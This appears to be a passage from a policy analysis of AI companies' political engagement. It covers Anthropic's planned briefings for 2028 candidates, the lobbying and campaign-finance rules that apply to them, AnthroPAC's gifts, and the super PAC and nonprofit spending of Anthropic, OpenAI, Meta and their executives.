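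Executives who testify before Congress need a written statement as well as rehearsed answers. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* quoted from testimony that Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, prepared for one hearing. Altman admitted that artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI aims to build, is "weakly defined", but called it "the most powerful tool ever created". He also argued that an American-led version had to prevail over an authoritarian one. Staff write such statements to withstand hostile questions and later quotation, which probably helps explain why the statements contain more broad claims than specific commitments.

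Testimony before a congressional committee is not a lobbying contact under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, so the company need not report the cost of preparing it as lobbying unless staff use the same material to lobby. A private meeting with a senator about a bill does count as lobbying, and so does preparing for it, though few chief executives lobby enough to have to register as lobbyists.

### Known contacts with likely 2028 candidates

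Several possible 2028 presidential candidates have already dealt with AI companies, in every documented case while holding public office. The best-known Republican example is Vice President JD Vance, who joined Bessent in April 2026 to question Amodei, Altman, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Satya Nadella of Microsoft on a call about AI security and cyberattacks, a week before Anthropic released its Mythos model. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relayed the account from CNBC. Because Vance was asking the questions, the call was closer to an official inquiry than to a company briefing, but it still gave four chief executives a chance to explain AI risk to a possible next president.

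The Democratic Governors Association held its annual meeting at a Phoenix resort in December 2025. Newsom, Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, Andy Beshear of Kentucky and Wes Moore of Maryland, all possible presidential candidates, took part. Moore and Shaw obtained the attendee list, which included OpenAI's head of US and Canadian policy, Chan Park, two people from Meta, two from Google and three from Microsoft. One of the Meta staff, Mona Pasquil Rogers, had been an adviser to Newsom. Moore and Shaw did not name Anthropic among the companies present. The list shows that lobbyists and governors attended the same closed event, but not who spoke to whom or about what.

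Whitmer also appeared with Altman on 1 June 2026, at the groundbreaking for a one-gigawatt data centre in Saline, Michigan. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) praised her for helping to create the conditions for such projects. WKAR's *Gov. Whitmer faces online criticism for Saline data center event* (2026) described the online backlash to her appearance, and Fortune (2026) reported that Democrats clashed over it. Being seen with an AI executive is now a political liability for a Democrat with a primary ahead. That gives candidates a reason to prefer private briefings, which voters cannot judge.

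Meeting AI companies does not reliably bring politicians round to their views. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut senator with possible presidential ambitions, travelled to Silicon Valley in March 2025 and met leading AI developers, venture capitalists, whistleblowers and academics. An aide told Axios (2025) that the companies and investors had one clear message, that beating China was worth any sacrifice. Murphy afterwards wrote that their talk of American values was "whitewash" and that only profit guided the industry. He had also seen Altman and others embrace regulation on Capitol Hill and then retreat from it after Trump returned to office. His reaction suggests that a briefing is less persuasive to a politician who has other sources and remembers the company's earlier positions.

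All of this involved officials doing their jobs. There is no public record of a 2028 candidate or a candidate's adviser attending a session of Anthropic's new program, which may not be surprising because the company only recently advertised for someone to build it.

### What outsiders made of the program

Bruce Freed is president of the Center for Political Accountability, a non-partisan group that presses companies to disclose their political spending. He told Forlini that companies usually deal with presidential campaigns through their government affairs staff, and that their people may help with fundraising or policy. He had not seen anything as formal as Anthropic's program, and he read it as an attempt at "shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". "Shaping" fits a company that wants to explain its case for governing AI to every serious candidate. "Staving off" fits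 less well because Amodei has publicly called for regulation, although a company can support rules in general and still work to soften the one that would burden it most.

Katie Harbath, who runs the technology policy firm Anchor Change, had a simpler explanation, that Anthropic was starting a relationship with "whomever will be in the White House in 2029". That would explain why it wants to brief both parties, since nobody knows who will win. Her view is compatible with Freed's, because a company builds relationships with a future administration partly to influence it. Forlini also pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, which makes good relations with the White House very valuable to investors. OpenAI was hiring at the same time, but for a conventional lobbying job, a US Congressional Lead to advance its legislative priorities.

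Harbath led Facebook's elections team during the 2016 campaign. Kreiss and McGregor (2018), in *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication*, interviewed staff at Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft, along with people who had run digital operations for that year's presidential campaigns. They found that staff from Facebook, Google and Twitter went well beyond selling advertising and acted almost as digital consultants, helping campaigns with strategy, content and execution. The companies organised their teams by party. Donald Trump's campaign let company employees work alongside its digital staff in San Antonio, while Hillary Clinton's turned down Facebook's offer to do the same.

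The 2016 arrangement went further than a briefing, because employees worked with a campaign for weeks and helped it win votes, whereas Anthropic has proposed to explain a subject and leave. But Anthropic's plan bears more directly on regulation, since the subject of its briefings is how the government should regulate companies like Anthropic. Facebook was helping a customer use a product, and any effect on regulation was a side benefit. Kreiss and McGregor did find that the companies hoped to build relationships that would help their lobbying, as well as promote their products and earn advertising revenue, which supports Harbath's reading. The relationships did not protect the companies for long, since politicians in both parties spent the next few years attacking them. Facebook said in 2018 that it would stop sending staff to work in campaign offices.

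An AI developer could easily end up following the 2016 model. After hearing how Claude works, a campaign may ask for help using it to draft speeches or sort voter data. An employee who agrees is no longer just explaining policy but providing the campaign with a service.

### When a briefing counts as lobbying or as a contribution

The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts with officials, not candidates, so a briefing for a candidate who holds no covered federal post is generally not reportable lobbying, even if the company argues for a bill throughout. The covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, White House staff and senior agency appointees. Governors are not covered, although state lobbying laws often apply to contacts with them. After Newsom and Whitmer leave office in January 2027, a company could brief either of them without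 reporting it as lobbying at all.

The same gap exists during the transition. Most members of a president-elect's team are private citizens until the inauguration. On a plain reading of the act, a company need not report discussing a draft executive order with them, though it would have to report the same conversation a week into the new administration.

Campaign finance law bars a company from giving a campaign free services, and a policy briefing may also count as something of value. No rule exempts such briefings by name. However, the law is probably best read as treating a company that tells a candidate what it thinks about AI as engaging in ordinary political speech, which has no market price. The FEC's coordination rules support this reading. They let a candidate answer an outside group's questions about policy positions without making the group's later advertising count as coordinated,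 as long as the two do not discuss the campaign's "plans, projects, activities, or needs".

Information can have value, however. Under FEC regulations, unpublished poll results are an in-kind contribution when a candidate accepts them, but results that were already public are exempt. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, wrote in his 2019 report that damaging information about an opponent might also count as a contribution, but that no court had ruled that it did. The legal risk therefore grows as a briefing becomes more exclusive and more useful for winning votes. If an Anthropic employee added a slide to an otherwise lawful briefing with unpublished results from the company's planned polling operation, showing how the candidate's voters respond to AI as an issue, the slide could be an illegal corporate contribution.

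These rules apply before a candidate formally announces. Someone "testing the waters" for a federal campaign may pay for that only with money a candidate could lawfully accept, which excludes corporate money. A company therefore cannot give a prospective candidate free research in 2027 on the grounds that the campaign does not exist yet.

When a sitting senator runs for president, talking to the senator about a bill or federal AI policy is still a lobbying contact, even on the campaign trail. The campaign's policy director is not covered unless he or she also works for the Senate, so company staff could give the director the same talk without reporting it. A session only on how language models work might fall outside the act even with the senator present, but a briefing on AI policy would be hard to keep that narrow. Reporting would not reveal much, because companies list the issues they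 lobbied on and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or an agency, but not the people they met.

A campaign might ask a developer for a ten-page AI plan that the candidate can publish as his or her own. If employees write it on company time without charging the campaign, the company has made an illegal contribution, because a consultant would charge for the work. The campaign could instead pay the normal price or use a paper the company has already published. An employee could also write the plan as a volunteer. FEC regulations allow volunteers to make incidental use of their employer's offices and equipment, and treat up to one hour a week or four hours a month as acceptable. But if a manager asks researchers to volunteer, the work is an assignment and not volunteering. Smaller requests are harder to classify. A long email answering a campaign's questions about a draft proposal looks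 more like conversation than consultancy, but the FEC has not had enough members to confirm this.

In 2028, a company could easily offer a briefing to candidates of both parties and have only one party accept. In polling that Colvin cited, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to feel more concerned than excited about AI, so Democratic candidates may be keener to hear about its risks. A one-sided response does not turn a lawful briefing into a contribution. When a candidate speaks to a company's whole workforce, for example, FEC regulations require the company to give a similar opportunity to rivals who ask for one, but nobody has to accept. However, offering an unlawful gift to every candidate does not make it lawful. In 1996 the FEC told CompuServe, an early online service, that it could not give free accounts to federal candidates, even if it offered them to all candidates. In 2018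 it let Microsoft provide campaigns with extra account security at no additional charge, because Microsoft had commercial reasons to protect its customers and would offer the service without regard to party. Free access to a chatbot, offered mainly to win goodwill, looks more like the CompuServe case. A general talk about AI policy probably resembles neither case, since companies do not normally charge for explaining their views.

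A briefing and a later PAC contribution to the same candidate can both be legal, because the company pays for the briefing and employees' voluntary gifts fund the contribution. The Supreme Court held in *McCormick v. United States* (1991) that prosecutors must show an explicit promise of official action in return for a campaign contribution to prove extortion by an official. Without such a promise, the problem is one of appearances, and Anthropic has made it harder to avoid by having the same employee brief candidates and recommend which of them to support. A candidate who knows this has a reason to agree with the briefer. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by keeping briefing notes from whoever applies its giving criteria, but it has not said it will.

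The legal risk is greater if the company also pays for election advertising. Suppose a campaign adviser mentions during a briefing that the candidate needs help in two states. If the company then uses that information to buy ads there, or passes it to an outside group that does, the FEC could treat the ads as coordinated with the campaign.

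## Company PACs and direct corporate contributions

A company PAC avoids the coordination problem because it gives money to the campaign openly and its staff may discuss the gift with the candidate, but the law keeps these gifts small. AnthroPAC, which Anthropic registered on 3 April 2026, had raised $403,937 by 14 October, according to *AnthroPAC* (2026), a page that the AI news site Transformer compiles from FEC filings.

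### Who gives and who decides

Anthropic may ask nearly all its salaried staff to give to its PAC at any time, but federal law bars contributions from foreign nationals who are not permanent residents, including engineers on work visas. Under FEC guidance, the company may not ask outside lawyers, consultants or former employees to contribute unless they own stock in it. If Anthropic sells shares to the public as planned, it will be able to ask individual shareholders too.

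About fifty people, including co-founders Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, had given the yearly maximum of $5,000. Their gifts made up more than 60% of the PAC's money. More than twenty others, including a third co-founder, Jared Kaplan, had each given $2,080 in five instalments of $416. Twelve such instalments would total $4,992, so they had probably set up monthly payroll deductions to stay just under the cap.

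Anthropic can pay AnthroPAC's running costs itself, and according to FEC training notes these include travel to political events and prizes at fundraisers. In April Anthropic offered $230,000 a year for someone to run the PAC and the company's other giving, more than the $198,250 AnthroPAC had given to candidates by December. The PAC's listed gifts add up to almost exactly what it had spent by mid-October, so hardly any of the employees' money went to overhead.

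Political staff and lobbyists recommend recipients under the written criteria on AI safety and democratic governance. In its October posting, Anthropic did not name the members of AnthroPAC's board or say what happens if the board and the company's leaders disagree. Federal rules let a company control its PAC, so Anthropic does not have to give a vote to the employees who fund AnthroPAC.

### Two limits of $5,000

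When Anthropic registered the PAC, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported that employees could give "up to $5,000 per candidate" for the 2026 cycle. This confuses two rules that both set a $5,000 limit. Bloomberg Government correctly described the cap on employees as $5,000 per person per year.

The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists that cap separately from the limit on what the PAC may give each candidate. The cap applies no matter how many candidates the PAC supports.

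Suppose 100 employees each give the maximum in one year, so that the PAC has $500,000.

| | New PAC | PAC with multicandidate status |
|---|---|---|
| Most it may give one candidate per election | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Most it may give one candidate for a primary and a general election | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Candidates it could support at that level with $500,000 | 71 | 50 |

A PAC that raises more money can support more candidates, but the limit on what it can give each one stays the same. Forming more committees does not raise that limit, because affiliated PACs share it, according to the FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)*.

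AnthroPAC could not qualify for the higher limit until 3 October 2026, six months after it registered and a month before the general election. Because the higher limit applies as soon as a PAC qualifies, AnthroPAC could have given a candidate $3,500 for a summer primary, $3,500 for the general election, and another $1,500 in October, a total of $8,500. It gave 25 candidates exactly $3,500 each, and gave Senator James Risch, an Idaho Republican, $7,500. The amount Risch received is within the limits for one primary and one general election only if some of it came after the PAC qualified.

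For gifts to parties, multicandidate status lowers the limit. A new PAC may give a national party committee $44,300 a year, but one with multicandidate status may give only $15,000. AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the parties' House and Senate campaigns. It made all four gifts before October, while it could still have given each committee nearly three times as much.

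Anthropic has given $40 million of company money to an outside group, Public First Action, in two gifts of $20 million each. The total is about a hundred times what AnthroPAC had raised. To raise $20 million in a year, AnthroPAC would need 4,000 people to give the maximum.

### What a small cheque can buy

A candidate can spend a PAC's gift on whatever the campaign needs, including staff, travel and legal help. If an outside group pays for any of these, the payment counts as a contribution, and the group has to guess what the campaign wants. The candidate's money also buys more television advertising, because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rate in the last weeks before an election, while outside groups pay the market price. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* made this case for direct gifts, but it was describing donations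 from many individual employees, which can add up to a large sum for one candidate. A PAC's $10,000, by contrast, will rarely change a race in which the candidates spend millions.

Company PAC contributions probably matter mainly for the access they bring. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in January 2021 that the company's PAC was important because politicians invite contributors to their events and weekend retreats, not because of the size of its cheques.

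The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experimental test of this in 2016. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, telling some that the attendees were donors and others only that they were constituents. Members and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when the office was told the attendees were donors. The donors were individuals, though, and a company that already employs well-connected lobbyists may gain less.

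Anthropic says its two gifts to Public First Action, totaling $40 million, were solely for the group's work on public education and policy, and that the group may not use them to influence any election.

### Whom AnthroPAC supported

Anthropic promised to support both parties, and AnthroPAC's gifts bear that out. The totals below come from adding up the gifts on Transformer's list.

| Recipients | Democrats | Republicans |
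|---|---|---|
| Candidates | $94,250 to 38 people | $104,000 to 43 people |
| House and Senate party committees | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| PACs tied to groups of House or Senate members | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $149,250 | $139,000 |

Another $33,500 went to smaller committees, including one for Laurel Lee, a Republican congresswoman from Florida. Even if all of that had gone to one party, that party would have received no more than 57% of the total.

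AnthroPAC was much less even-handed between incumbents and challengers. At least 80 of the 81 candidates already sat in Congress. The possible exception is Mike Rogers, which is the name of both Michigan's Republican Senate nominee and the Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee. Of the 29 senators on the list, 18 did not face re-election until 2028 or 2030, and together they received $55,000. One was Mark Kelly, a possible presidential candidate in 2028. Gifts to senators who are not on the ballot can't affect that year's results, so they are more likely meant to build good relationships with those senators.

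Many recipients also hold posts that matter to Anthropic's business. Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone are the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles many AI bills. Jack Reed and Adam Smith are the senior Democrats on the two armed services committees, which oversee the Pentagon. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon for much of the year. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner lead the Senate Intelligence Committee. Company PACs in other industries choose recipients similarly.

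It is hard to tell how much the AI safety criterion affects who receives AnthroPAC's money. In 2025 Guthrie's committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Dario Amodei publicly opposed. AnthroPAC still gave Guthrie $3,500. Anthropic evidently does not require recipients to agree with it on major bills, which counts against the suspicion that it pays for votes. But if a politician can meet the criterion while trying to block the state laws Anthropic supports, the criterion excludes few people. Most of the gifts may also predate the written criteria, which did not appear in Anthropic's job postings until October.

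Employees made very different choices with their own money. They gave $263,000 directly to Alex Bores's congressional campaign, according to Transformer's *Anthropic*. That is more than AnthroPAC gave to all its candidates combined. They also gave about $202,000 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, and $192,000 to Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator running for Congress. All three are Democrats, and none is on the PAC's list.

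### The Democratic lean of earlier donations

Critics doubt that a company whose leaders have mostly supported Democrats can be bipartisan. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats before firm's federal AI vendor list* added up donations by Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors over recent election cycles. Amodei, the chief executive, gave a little over $214,000, about 0.12% of the total, to recipients including Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and the Democratic National Committee. He also endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post he later deleted.

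The $174 million is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic. It includes money that investors gave for their own reasons, so the total would rise if a wealthy Democratic donor bought a stake, even if nothing changed at the company. A total for Democrats also means little without the total that the same people gave to Republicans. Amodei's record is better evidence because he runs the company, and the employees' gifts to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel are consistent with it. The critics are right that the people in charge and many of the staff lean Democratic, but AnthroPAC's gifts don't show the same lean.

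Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, recently personally gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). That is more than twice what AnthroPAC gave to Republican candidates. Brown's earlier donations had not gone to Republicans, and Shultz noted that the change coincided with Anthropic's attempts to win over the Trump administration.

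### The PACs of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Google set up its PAC in 2006 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2011. Microsoft and Amazon have also had PACs for years, and all four companies' PACs have long qualified for the $5,000 limit. AnthroPAC can now qualify too, so Anthropic is much closer to the larger companies in this kind of giving than in lobbying. OpenAI has chosen not to have a PAC.

The older PACs restricted their giving after 6 January 2021, when a mob attacked the Capitol and 147 Republicans in Congress then voted to reject some of the electoral votes from the 2020 presidential election. Microsoft said its PAC would give nothing to those members through the 2022 elections, and Google made a similar promise. Amazon suspended its gifts to the same members, while Facebook paused all its PAC's giving. The rule at Microsoft and Google was narrow and temporary, but anyone could check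 it by comparing the PACs' gifts with the list of votes.

Anthropic's "commitment to democratic governance" is broader and much harder to check. AnthroPAC gave $2,500 to Senator Rick Scott of Florida and $3,500 to Representative Guy Reschenthaler of Pennsylvania, both of whom voted to reject Pennsylvania's electoral votes. Anthropic may mean something else by the phrase, such as democratic control of AI, or it may have decided not to rule out politicians over a five-year-old vote. Publishing the criteria in full would show which explanation is right.

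### Corporate money in state races

State rules on corporate contributions vary. Texas bans corporate gifts to candidates, while Virginia allows them without limit. California, New York and Illinois, which passed the three best-known state laws on frontier AI, all permit them within limits. In California a company could give a legislative candidate up to $5,900 per election in 2025 and 2026, and in New York it may give up to $5,000 a year across all candidates and committees. In these states, a developer can therefore give company money to the legislators who write the rules for its models, but not to members of Congress. Google and Microsoft have both given company money to California legislators. Anthropic also plans to give at the state level, but did not name the states in its October posting.

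Gifts to state candidates are harder to trace than gifts to federal candidates. A PAC that works only in state and local races does not have to register with the FEC, so it reports to state agencies, each with its own database. Shultz had to search several of these databases to find that Brown gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee.

Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while state legislators were considering new AI safety rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026). Massachusetts bans corporate contributions to candidates, so Anthropic could not have given to the candidates itself. The employees' total is nearly a third of what AnthroPAC gave to congressional candidates nationwide.

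### Conventions and inaugurations

Companies may not give to a national party, but they may help pay for its convention through a host committee, a nonprofit usually organised by local civic and business leaders. Federal rules set no limit on these gifts, and the committee reports them to the FEC. Companies can also give goods and services, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it supplied technology but no cash to the Republican convention in Cleveland. In 2028 an AI developer could probably offer a host committee free use of its models, which it could not lawfully offer to the nominee's campaign. A company PAC with multicandidate status can contribute more directly, by giving up to $45,000 a year to each national party's separate convention account.

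Inaugural committees, which pay for the balls, concerts and dinners when a president takes office, may also accept unlimited corporate money. They must report donations of $200 or more to the FEC within 90 days of the ceremony. Companies with large federal contracts, such as Boeing, routinely give to them. Donald Trump's committee raised about $239 million for his second inauguration in January 2025, and Meta, Google and Amazon each gave $1 million. Sam Altman gave $1 million of his own money, not OpenAI's.

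Donors give to an inauguration after they know who won, so the gift cannot affect the election, but it is useful for getting on good terms with the new administration. A company PAC would need to give the maximum to 100 candidates to match Meta's gift to the inaugural committee.

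## Outside groups and personal donations: whose money counts as the company's

Super PACs and nonprofit groups can take gifts of any size, so the largest sums in AI politics go to them rather than to candidates. Much of this money comes from people who own, run or work for AI companies, and reporters often describe it as the companies' own. Fortune (2026), for example, covered a New York primary as a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI.

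Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology writer Molly White, tracks political giving by 18 AI-related companies in the 2026 election cycle. It counts $199 million in total and attributes 47% to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 25% (about $50 million) to OpenAI and 10% to Anthropic. But OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had given nothing to any candidate, campaign or super PAC.

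Both can be true, because OpenAI was talking about company funds, while the tracker's figure matches the personal gifts of OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The couple gave $50 million to two super PAC networks, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that reviewed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Half went to Leading the Future and half to MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump.

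Which company looks like the bigger donor depends on whose money one counts.

| Source of the money | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Company treasury | $40 million to Public First Action | Nothing to candidates, campaigns or super PACs, by its own account |
| Senior executives and their spouses | $1 million from Dario Amodei to Public First PAC; $250,000 from Tom Brown to a Republican super PAC | $50 million from the Brockmans to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. |
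| Other employees | About $3.9 million to campaigns and super PACs | About $700,000 to campaigns and super PACs |
| Investors | Part of the $174 million to Democrats that the Washington Examiner added up over several cycles | $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz to Leading the Future |

Anthropic has given by far the most company money. OpenAI leads when executives' gifts are included, and adding investors' gifts makes the totals so large that the companies' own decisions hardly affect them. The employee figures are rough minimums because they include direct gifts only up to March 2026.

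### Company money: Anthropic and Public First Action

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The group is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with ties to three super PACs: Public First PAC, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats; and Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans. Anthropic chose the recipient, paid from its own funds and announced both gifts, so nobody disputes that this is the company's money, though people do dispute what it pays for.

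Anthropic (2026) restricted both gifts to public education and policy work, so neither can be used in federal, state or local elections. Hadas Gold of CNN mistakenly called Public First Action itself a super PAC when she reported the first gift in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. Futurism did the same, though it also described the group as a nonprofit that can air political ads without naming its donors.

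The restriction probably also lowers Anthropic's legal risk as a self-described federal contractor, because a gift that the recipient may not spend on elections is easier to defend than one it could pass to a super PAC.

How much the restriction rules out depends on how strictly Public First Action interprets the word "influence". Anthropic wanted the second gift to raise "the salience of this urgent policy debate", and it called on candidates as well as policymakers to propose safety measures. An advertisement about the dangers of AI could help a candidate without naming them. For example, if the group ran it in a district where only one candidate was campaigning on AI safety, voters could easily make the connection.

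### When a restricted gift frees money for elections

A more general objection is that money is fungible. A group can obey a restriction on a gift and still have more to spend on elections, because the gift pays for work that other donors' money would otherwise have covered.

Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million from donors who set no conditions, and plans to spend $7 million on public education and $3 million on elections. A company then offers it money for education only.

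| Restricted gift | What the group does | Education | Elections | Extra for elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Follows its original plan | $7 million | $3 million | – |
| $3 million | Keeps its education work the same size | $7 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| $3 million | Adds the gift to its planned education work | $10 million | $3 million | None |
| $20 million | Pays for education only from the gift | $20 million | $10 million | $7 million |

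In the second row, the company's $3 million has the same effect as a gift for elections. In the third, the company has paid for education that would not otherwise have happened. The last row shows that a restricted gift can free up no more than the group would have spent on the restricted purpose anyway. Here that was $7 million, so the other $13 million has to go to new education work.

A restricted gift can free up money for elections and also raise the limit that tax law puts on a 501(c)(4) group's election spending. Lawyers often treat half of a group's total spending as that limit, although the tax authorities have never set a figure. On that reading, the group in the example could spend just under $5 million on elections before the gift. With an extra $20 million to spend on education, it could put all $10 million of its other money into elections and stay well under half.

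*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, from Axios, reports that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June 2026. If the group kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, whom it does not have to name. But if elections can take up no more than half of its spending, a group that spends $10 million on them in a year has to spend more than that on other things. Anthropic's first $20 million would cover that other spending. Without it, Public First Action would have had to raise the money elsewhere or send less to the super PAC. The objection therefore probably has some force here, though outsiders can't measure the effect without knowing what the group had budgeted before Anthropic gave.

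The restriction still matters because Public First Action has to spend $40 million on work other than elections, whereas it could have passed a good part of an unrestricted gift to its super PACs. Anthropic could go further by requiring the group to keep up its previous education spending from other funds. Congress attaches a similar condition, known as "supplement, not supplant", to federal money for schools. Anthropic mentioned no such term when it announced the second gift.

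### Meta's own super PACs

Meta has made less effort to keep company money away from elections. In August 2025 it set up a super PAC for state races in California called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell Meta. A month later it started the American Technology Excellence Project for races in other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had added two more, Forge the Future Project to support Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow to support Democrats, and that the four had a combined budget of $65 million.

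It makes sense for Meta to spend on state elections, because state legislatures have passed the main AI laws and the ban on gifts by federal contractors does not apply to those elections. Meta created its political groups for its own purposes and pays for them, which makes them the clearest example of company money in elections. Their budget is larger than Anthropic's two gifts combined, and they are free to spend it on candidates.

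Citation Needed's percentages seem to leave much of this out. The 15 companies below Anthropic together account for 18% of the total, or about $36 million, which is less than the $65 million budget of Meta's groups alone. Meta may not have paid in the full amount when White compiled the figures, or the tracker may miss committees that report to state agencies. Meta has put far more company money into elections than OpenAI has, but OpenAI looks like a much bigger political spender in the tracker.

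### Executives' own money

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future had $100 million behind it when it began in August 2025, but much of that had only been promised. The network raised $50.8 million in 2025, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The Brockmans gave $25 million, which brings the four donors' share to about 98%. By June 2026 the network had raised $75 million, according to the Tech Oversight Project. Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their gifts by then, so the same four people still accounted for nearly all of the money.

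A super PAC with so few donors would normally have to listen to each of them. Leading the Future keeps some of the money and passes the rest to affiliates. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the super PAC sent $10 million each to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones.

Leading the Future had announced that Greg and Anna Brockman would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it said the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company, and that he and Anna had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times obtained the message and published it at the end of September, as Stan (2026) recounted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to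 an AI super PAC*. The couple fulfilled only half of this $50 million pledge, which is separate from the $50 million total they gave to two different groups.

In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) credited staff pressure for the change. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, claimed that pressure from outside the company had also helped. Brockman had also said in May that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending decisions. He could cancel the gift without asking anyone, as one would expect if the money was his own. But he explained the decision to OpenAI's staff in terms of the gift's effect on the company, so he evidently saw some connection between the gift and his job.

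Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in May 2026. His support for regulation does not make the gift any more or less Anthropic's than Brockman's was OpenAI's. Amodei's gift is closer to his company in one respect, because the super PAC is tied to a nonprofit that Anthropic was already funding, while OpenAI says it has never funded Leading the Future. People at Anthropic supplied much of the about $3.4 million that Public First PAC raised that quarter, Axios reported, and the PAC passed nearly all of what it raised to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spends it on Democrats. The company pays for the network's education work, while its chief executive and staff help pay for the network's election work. This is lawful, but it makes the restriction on Anthropic's gifts less of a barrier than it first appears.

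Other donations by executives and their spouses may have little to do with AI rules. Michelle Valentine, an entrepreneur married to Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, began donating to Republicans in April 2026, making more than half a dozen gifts at the legal maximum that month. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) found no earlier federal donations by her. Like Brown's own gift, hers came while Anthropic was courting the administration, but she does not work for Anthropic, and the timing is the only evidence linking her gifts to the company.

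### OpenAI's statement and the dispute over it

OpenAI had explained its position before the argument about Brockman became heated. Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, told staff in a memo the week of Anthropic's first gift that OpenAI would not make similar donations. He told CNN's Gold that OpenAI stayed out of PACs and 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. He also said AI policy should transcend partisan politics.

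Control is a sensible reason to stay out. A company that gives to a super PAC can't decide which ads the group runs, but still gets some of the blame for them. OpenAI was blamed even though it hadn't given. It also gave up less by staying out than a rival without wealthy supporters would have, because OpenAI's president and some of its investors were already funding a group that wanted light regulation.

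By May, employees were raising concerns with Lehane's team about Leading the Future. Gizmodo reported that on 28 May Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI was funding the group. On 1 June the company gave a fuller answer in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said it had not given to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, had no employee-funded PAC, and would be open about any change. It also said that the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future was personal, that OpenAI did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

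The statement is mostly about money and the present. It does not mention that Lehane helped start Leading the Future, and its list of what OpenAI had not funded leaves out 501(c)(4) groups. Both omissions are relevant to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, which concerned Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) group affiliated with the super PAC.

On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that the funders dealt directly with Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, the two operatives who run Leading the Future. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI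 said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer might have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as many reporters do. By his own account, he was not in the conversations between the funders and the people who ran the network, so he may not have known whose account the money came from. The denials about funding are specific. Anyone can check them against the super PACs' FEC filings, which name the Brockmans, but outsiders cannot check them for Build American AI because the group does not have to disclose its donors.

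His remark that funders "have a say" is harder to dismiss, because it applies no matter whose account the money came from. If donors are consulted, OpenAI's president had some influence over the group while he was running OpenAI. Lehane has also confirmed that he was consulted when the network was being set up, and that he advised Brockman on political giving "in a very general way". People in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the network, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI says Lehane is not currently involved.

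The network's positions also moved in the same direction as OpenAI's that spring. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability and endorsed the stricter SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, with reservations about the audits. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote it. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. OpenAI may have influenced the network, or both may have been adjusting to voters who had turned against light regulation. OpenAI's influence would not readily explain why Leading the Future kept funding candidates who opposed strict rules.

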